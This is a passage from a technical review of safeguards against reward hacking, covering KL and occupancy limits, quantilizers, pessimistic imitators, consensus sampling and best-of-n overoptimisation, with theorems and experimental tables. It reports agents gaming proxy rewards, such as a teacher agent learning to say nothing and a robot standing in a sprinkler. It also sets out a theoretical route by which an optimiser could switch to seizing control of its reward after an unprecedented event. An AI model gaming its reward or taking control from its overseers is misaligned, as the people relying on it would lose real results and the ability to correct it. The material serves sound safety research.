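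$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two policies' occupancy measures, or how often they visit each state and take each action there. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the base policy, that part has a variance of $1-\rho^2$.

With the milder exploit, a 50% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.04 points. Its actual gain is 0.24. For the 10% quantilizer, the bound is −0.52 points, although the actual gain is 0.37. The bound is valid but conservative, and it stops guaranteeing a gain well before quantilizing stops being useful. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

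### Small changes that add up

Limits on how far a chatbot may depart from trusted behaviour usually compare the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that over long tasks, no such limit can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or a related divergence, and however the designer scales it.

Their counterexample uses a state that an agent can leave but never re-enter. Suppose the agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the agent spends about half its weighted time in the bad state. A new policy that raises the chance to 2% increases that share to about two thirds, yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state and zero in the bad state. With longer tasks and proportionally smaller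 chances of moving to the bad state, the divergence per step approaches zero, but the share of time spent there still rises by about the same amount.

Something similar happened in their simulation of a diabetes patient. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing the two policies' occupancy measures shows this drift directly. Kosoy's quantilal control also limits occupancy, but it caps the largest ratio between the occupancy measures instead of using their chi-squared divergence.

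Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and they use it to reduce the reward for states and actions that the base policy seldom visits.

They tested the method in five environments: traffic, glucose, a simulated pandemic, a small gridworld and a language model. In the pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

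| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
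| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Every limit prevented the collapse seen in the first row. In glucose control, limits on actions did slightly worse than the base policy, while limits on occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing occupancies instead of actions. The choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference in glucose control but mattered much more in the tomato gridworld. In the pandemic task, even the chi-squared occupancy limit achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain.

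The table overstates how well all the limits work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by the true reward it gave, as Krakovna and colleagues did in their gridworlds.

For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13 points, about half the variation between the KL runs. There was no separate occupancy result, because the two comparisons are the same when a model gives one response to one prompt. They will differ once models are trained over conversations or with tools, where the user's reply or a tool's output affects what happens next.

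Laidlaw and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Huang and others that also replaces KL with chi-squared for language models. The method, *chi-squared preference optimisation*, learns directly from recorded preferences instead of generating new responses during training. That work is mainly theoretical, so the small difference in the table is more direct evidence of how much the change helps in practice.

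### Preparing for the worst reward

The penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues comes from a lower bound that is not as tight as it could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\,:\,\mathrm{corr}(R,\,\hat r)=\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

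The inner problem has an exact solution. In standard deviations, any such true reward equals $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times some quantity uncorrelated with the proxy. The designer knows nothing about that second quantity, so the worst case is that it falls wherever the policy has moved. The guaranteed gain is then

$$\rho\,\hat G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat G^2}.$$

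The correlation makes higher proxy scores partly trustworthy, and subtracting $\hat G^2$ gives the policy credit for moving towards them. For the 10% quantilizer with the milder exploit, this improves the guarantee from −0.52 points to −0.42. For the 50% quantilizer, the guarantee rises only from 0.044 to 0.048.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the chi-squared occupancy penalty in the same five environments. The table's worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0. The other columns give the actual true reward.

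| Environment | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, max-min | True reward, base policy | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model | −1.8 | −0.1 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

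The max-min method has a better worst case in every environment, by a very large margin in traffic and the pandemic. Its true reward is higher in two environments and lower in three. For the language model, both methods gained about half a point or less.

All the worst-case figures are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the base policy. An exact solution could never score below zero, because the agent could copy the base policy. The training must therefore have stopped well short of the best solution to the max-min problem. Part of the difficulty is estimating occupancies. In theory, the penalty is infinite wherever the base policy never goes, but in the traffic simulation, agents trained with the occupancy penalty still spent 0.04% of their time in such places. Training the estimating network more thoroughly cut this by about half, and the max-min agents never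 entered those places.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, so the worst case becomes much milder. The worst-case result was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the guarantee depended on a correct list of features. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's own features, some of which the agent had not seen in training, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

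### Who has to know the correlation?

The designer must choose $\rho$ for both methods, and a wrong value can greatly reduce the true reward. In traffic, max-min training with $\rho = 0.3$ gave a true reward of −750, compared with −1,004 for the base policy. The reward was −1,428 with $\rho = 0.1$ and −1,337 with $\rho = 0.9$. The tomato robot scored 8.24 with $\rho = 0.4$, but less than 0.4 with either $\rho = 0.1$ or $\rho = 0.9$. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, which would have worked in those two environments, but in glucose control only values of 0.7 and above beat the base policy.

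A designer can estimate $\rho$ by having experts judge the true reward of a sample of the base policy's behaviour and correlating their judgements with the proxy. If 100 judgements give a correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward can also be checked with an ordinary accuracy test. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.9.

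These estimates assume that the sample is representative, and rare disasters make that unlikely. In the example with the original exploit, a random sample of 100 plans misses the exploit nine times in ten. The designer would then find that the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly in the sample, and would set $\rho$ to 1 when it is really −0.16. At $\rho = 1$ both penalties vanish, and the agent simply maximises the proxy.

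## Can the trusted behaviour be learned from examples?

The bounds on harm compare an agent with its base policy. When the base policy is meant to be the behaviour of trusted people, developers train a model to predict people and use that model as the base policy, because nobody can write down how likely those trusted people are to take each possible action. An agent can stay close to the model and still do things the trusted people would never do.

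### Close to the model, far from the people

Training a model on examples of human behaviour makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small. The model must then give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can also give a little probability to things they never do. A KL penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small. The designers want $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{people})$ to be small, but KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so keeping the first two divergences small doesn't ensure that the third is small.

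Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with two outcomes. Suppose people never press a certain button, a model trained on their behaviour assigns a 1% chance to pressing it, and the agent copies the model exactly. The divergence from people to model is only 0.01 nats, and the divergence from agent to model is zero. But the divergence from agent to people is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button and people never do.

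An optimiser can amplify the model's error. If pressing the button scores well, an agent with a budget of 4.6 nats can press it every time. A 1% quantilizer could do the same, since it can make any action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the model. Its cap limits harm to 100 times the model's, not 100 times that of the people, who never press the button.

### How an optimiser exploits the model's uncertainty

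Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem persists even for an ideal learner, although more training data should leave fewer such errors. Their imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction in which every computer program is a hypothesis about how people act. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simple programs count for more. Programs gain weight when they predict people's actions well.

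The agent maximises a reward within a KL limit, measured from this imitator. The proof shows that a near-optimal policy can fit within a fairly small limit:

1. Take any program in the mixture. Write a twin that behaves identically until some event $E$ occurs, and from then on follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The twin is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward and a number that sets the target for the search, plus a fixed amount of code for the search itself.
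3. The twin therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
4. Until $E$ occurs, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. Every program has such a twin. When $E$ first occurs, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the near-optimal policy.

An agent that switches to this policy when $E$ occurs therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most

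$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \Delta \ln 2 \ \text{nats}.$$

A $\Delta$ of 30 bits is about 21 nats. The limit is the same whether the agent then acts a hundred or a million times, because after a few such actions the imitator starts to predict more of them. The agent can also wait for a suitable event without using any of its budget, by copying the imitator until the event occurs.

Cohen and colleagues take the claim that near-maximal reward is harmful from other work, not from the theorem. That work argues that a very capable agent could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of it from people. The theorem also matters only if the agent is clever enough to find a policy that does this and the reward is simple to describe. A program that adds up the scores an agent receives is very short, but one that contains a reward model with billions of parameters is long, which would make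 the bound too loose to matter.

The bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a clock reaching step one trillion is a new event, but it takes hardly any more words to describe than the clock reaching step one billion. However, the result covers all future time, and the simplest new event might come long after the agent has stopped working, so simple new events could run out faster within its lifetime. Still, developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

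Without an optimiser, the imitator would rarely behave this way, since a weight of $2^{-30}$ is about one in a billion. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a model trained only to imitate people would cause human extinction. One is that optimal behaviour is simpler to describe than human behaviour, so an imitator would come to behave optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that "people act like people, except in a few contexts where they act optimally" is a cumbersome explanation of the data. In the theorem, describing the exception takes $\Delta$ extra bits, which makes the behaviour rare in the imitator, but an optimiser can amplify any behaviour to which the imitator gives nonzero probability.

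### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. This was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which an agent learned to send empty replies. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral, an open model that was nearly state of the art at the time, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

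The usual KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that kept to a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student responded with empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5, and it uses very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't keep the whole conversation silent, but it used almost its whole budget to move in that direction. GPT-3.5, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

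| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A limit of 10 nats is looser than it may sound. If a model produces some kind of conversation with probability $p$, an agent that always produces that kind, and otherwise copies the model, has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the model. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can therefore always produce a kind of conversation that the model would produce only once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, attempts. With 20 nats, the conversation can be as rare as one in 485 million.

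Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model. They did not measure this, and text from the web may include damaged transcripts with empty turns, which would make silence more common in the data than it seems.

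The agent uses most of its budget on the first few replies. Once the transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral assigns high probability to another, so continuing to stay silent uses almost none of the budget. The total budget therefore matters here, rather than the average per token.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can find a simple pattern to which a predictive model gives too much probability, and can then keep the model following it. It did not test whether near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple regardless of how well it scores. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event or find a way to seize control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full effect. The results come from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned much less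 reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates, the *demonstrator*, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

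Suppose three hypotheses are plausible and equally likely.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 65% | 15% | 20% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 65% | 28% | 7% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

If hypothesis 1 is true, the person never takes action C. The ordinary average still gives C a 7% chance, which an optimiser could amplify, while the pessimistic imitator gives it none.

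The imitator ranks hypotheses by their current weight and treats a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. As long as the true demonstrator $\mu$ is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives any action a higher probability than $\mu$ does. A lower probability in the denominator can only raise the divergence, so for every policy $\pi$

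$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. The same inequality would make the quantilizer's cap hold relative to the person, because an action that is at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the imitator $\nu_\alpha$ is also at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the person's policy $\mu$. The optimiser, like the imitator, must be allowed to ask for help, because the imitator's probabilities don't add up to 1 and there may be no complete policy close to it.

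If $w$ is the true demonstrator's starting weight, the demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ makes this at least 99%, but designers would have to estimate $w$. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong.

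#### How often it has to ask

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks for help at step $t$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, requests for help must become rare eventually. The limit itself can be enormous. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows with roughly the fourth power of $1/w$, so halving the true demonstrator's starting weight multiplies it by 16.

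In a toy example, the imitator did far better than that. It learned to copy a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent's choices. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Clients needed a recommendation in only about three eighths of those steps, so the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of the steps that required one. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, the theoretical limit on the sum is about $10^{50}$. But the travel agent's behaviour depended on only 12 numbers, each with three possible values, and the imitator's hypotheses covered every combination.

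Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that presented this work, discussed how the number of requests would grow for realistic demonstrators. One reader constructed a case with $N$ hypotheses in which the imitator has to ask $N$ times, because a different decision is dangerous each time and the imitator can't tell which in advance. The post's author thought this unrealistic, since ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses. The remaining difficulty comes from hypotheses that predict people perfectly until a chosen moment, as the twins in the theorem do. According to another participant's sketch, the number of requests then depends mainly on how much weight such hypotheses have compared with the true one. The first reader saw a significant chance that this ratio is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the imitator ask far too often to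 be useful. The sketch's author was more optimistic that a better choice of starting weights could keep the ratio manageable.

Participants raised two further problems. Efficient learning methods tend to follow one good hypothesis, and running many side by side multiplies the computation needed for every decision. Asking for help may also be unsafe if many systems meet the same strange situation and all stop at once.

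#### Attempts to make it practical

Nobody knows how to compute a pessimistic imitator for a large language model. An obvious substitute is to train several models separately and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis. Models trained on similar text might all make the same wrong guess about a new situation.

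*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a method of this kind. The method picks one of $k$ models at random, draws an output from it, and finds the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. If it rejects $R$ outputs in a row, it abstains. With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, its probability of producing any given output is the lowest that any model gives that output, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to models instead of hypotheses.

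The combined system's chance of producing an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. If two of three models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, then with $s = 2$ and $R = 4$ the combined system does so at most four times in a million, however unsafe the third model is.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no unsafe images in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at $R = 1$ to zero at $R = 4$. With so few prompts, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the bad source stood out by giving its own images a probability of 1.

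Long text is much harder. Even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models can shrink exponentially with length. The pessimistic imitator has a similar problem. If each token had a 1% chance of triggering a request for help, the imitator would finish a 500-token answer unaided less than 1% of the time. These methods are better suited to short, constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

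A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), replaces abstention with a fallback that picks one of the rejected outputs. This makes the system more useful, but the models disagree on these outputs, and a pessimistic imitator would refer them to a person. The paper proves its safety bound as the number of rounds grows without limit, when the fallback should rarely be needed if the models overlap enough.

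*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for deciding when an agent should ask a mentor for help. The agent can make irreversible mistakes, and it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward and average number of questions per step both fall towards zero over time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and Cohen, 2024) applies pessimism to harm instead of imitation. It bounds the probability of harm by searching for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible given the data, because a simple vote among hypotheses could go against the correct one. Neither method supplies the base policy that a KL penalty or a quantilizer needs.

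### Whom should the model imitate?

Even a perfect model of a person might make a poor base policy. Given enough detail about the person's situation, it might predict their action almost with certainty, which would leave a quantilizer hardly anything to choose from. If the person takes one action 99.9% of the time, a 1% quantilizer also takes it at least 90% of the time, however much better the alternatives score.

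An imperfect model offers more variety, but some of it reflects the model's uncertainty rather than real differences in what people might do. An optimiser can't distinguish the two. A pessimistic imitator partly can, because it asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, while randomness that they all predict remains available.

Designers could also create variety deliberately, by predicting what a person would do if the options came in a different order or if a different word had just come to mind. People don't think of many good plans, so small changes like these could bring up reasonable alternatives. Some changes would also alter the right answer, as when a slightly warmer room changes whether to wear a jacket.

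Imitating many people, as language models do, also provides variety, but some of those people are careless or malicious. Suppose one programmer in 10,000 would hide a security flaw. If these programmers are equally common among the authors of the highest-scoring programs, a 1% quantilizer hides a flaw at the same rate. If they are ten times as common there, perhaps because hiding a flaw takes skill, the rate rises to one in 1,000. In the worst case it is one in 100. Selecting for skill is therefore dangerous to the extent that skill and bad intentions are correlated, or that bad intentions raise the score.

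Cohen and Hutter offer some reassurance about the most extreme harms. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation of anyone. They add that a model faithfully imitating a human author's story about an AI taking over the world wouldn't write a plan that works, because the author wouldn't know one.

This argument is reasonable for pure imitation, but it doesn't cover fraud, malware and other harms that people already know how to cause. It is also weaker for a system with powers that no person has had, since there is no record of how people would use them. And it doesn't apply once a quantilizer or a reward starts selecting among the model's outputs, because the result is no longer a faithful imitation.

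In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to avoid imitation because they think a model trained to imitate human text will plausibly pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Their proposed system would label most text as a claim someone made and treat it as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to copy. It could then estimate how likely an action is to cause a specified harm, and the surrounding software would withhold the action if the estimate was too high. A designer could use such a system to filter a base policy. However, they state only what the labelling step must achieve and give no complete algorithm for it. Their safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are likely in unprecedented situations.

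A more modest option is to imitate a small group of carefully chosen people. Cohen and colleagues require only that these people avoid the outcomes the designers want to prevent, so engineers who often write mediocre code might still be a good choice for preventing sabotage. But a smaller group provides fewer examples. An ordinary model would then have to guess more often about what these people would never do, and a pessimistic one would have to interrupt them for input more often.

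## Do these limits stop proxy exploitation in language models?

Two of these limits are already common in language models. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and a KL penalty holds a model near its starting point during training. Most developers use them to get better answers, not to guarantee anything about harm, but experiments on them are the best evidence of how such limits behave in practice.

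### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw from the base model $\pi_0$ scores no higher than response $y$. Best-of-n returns $y$ if all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$. When no two responses have the same score, the probability of this is

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - \big(F(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^n,$$

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show. Best-of-n can't return a response that it never drew, and each draw produces $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, so $\pi_n(y)$ is at most $n\,\pi_0(y)$. No response becomes more than $n$ times likelier. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same cap, and in both cases the expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the base model's.

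Under the same cap, the quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy score than best-of-10. A 10% quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of responses, but about 35% of the time none of the ten draws in best-of-10 lands there. In the example of 1,000 plans, both methods take the exploit about 1% of the time, but the average proxy score is 0.96 for the quantilizer and 0.92 for best-of-10.

Researchers often report a *win rate*, the chance that the selected response outscores a fresh one from the base model. Each of $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate of best-of-n on the proxy is $n/(n+1)$, or somewhat less if scores can tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, though many papers give it as the exact value. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence never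 exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model seldom writes the same response twice.

| $n$ | Most any response can gain | KL, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats | 90.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 100 times | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats | 99.0% | 99.5% |
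| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 nats | 6.91 nats | 99.9% | 99.95% |

These win rates hold for any proxy, however bad, so they reveal nothing about whether people would prefer the selected answers.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, and optimised language models against the proxies by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.

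The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

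The gain from best-of-n sampling falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain disappears only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A developer who drew 1,000 samples instead of 150 would lose about 5% of the gain, so modest overshooting does little harm in this set-up, at least on average.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the true reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve similar results, so a limit of 10 nats doesn't restrict both methods equally.

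Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made no measurable difference to a model's true reward at any given KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty raised the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy score and true reward. It also made the model stop diverging sooner, an effect they compare to stopping training early. Stopping early is useful if the developer knows roughly where true reward peaks, but the penalty doesn't help find that point. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on their training settings.

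Some newer methods learn directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

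### Finding the peak and hedging against it

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A flawed proxy doesn't always cause a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so more selection always helps.

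When the true reward rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. To locate it, let $u$ be a response's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let $r^*(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and the threshold is the $n$ at which this stops growing. Suppose the true reward equals $u$ up to the 90th percentile, and everything above that is worthless. A random response is worth 0.41 on average, best-of-3 gives 0.49, best-of-10 gives 0.29 and best-of-30 gives 0.04. The best quantilizer here, with $q$ at about 44%, does better at 0.56, while a 10% quantilizer gets nothing at all.

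Changing $n$ is a crude way to adjust the strength of selection. *Soft best-of-n* also draws $n$ responses, but picks response $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\hat r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\hat r_j/\beta}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is its proxy score. A large $\beta$ makes the choice nearly random, and a very small one gives ordinary best-of-n. As $n$ grows, the results approach $\pi^*$, the KL-regularised optimum with the same $\beta$. With few samples, soft best-of-n is much safer than $\pi^*$, because it still can't make any response more than $n$ times likelier. When the exploit among the 1,000 plans scores 10, a policy that matches $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$ takes it 92.8% of the time, but soft best-of-10 takes it only about 1% of the time.

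Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the best $n$ or $\beta$ using a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misjudge the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on a stronger reward model's preferences, corrupting a quarter of the labels in some runs. When these proxies caused true reward to rise and then fall, tuning recovered the peak. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it and sample from the base model.

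### Pessimism, noise and pooled models

Tuning sets the same strength of selection for every response, although a proxy may be reliable for familiar responses and useless for strange ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the proxy score.

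The test used up to 512 responses per problem from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The small network learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains mostly other kinds of reasoning.

| Accuracy | Reward model alone, best $n$ | Reward model alone, $n = 512$ | Reward model with penalty, $n = 512$ | Penalty alone, $n = 512$ |
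|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two less familiar benchmarks, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring the usual format. The penalty also offers no protection against an exploit that the base model produces often, because that exploit will look familiar.

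Training the small network doesn't require correct answers, but choosing the penalty's weight does. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples ranged from 72.5% with a low weight to 81.0% with a higher one.

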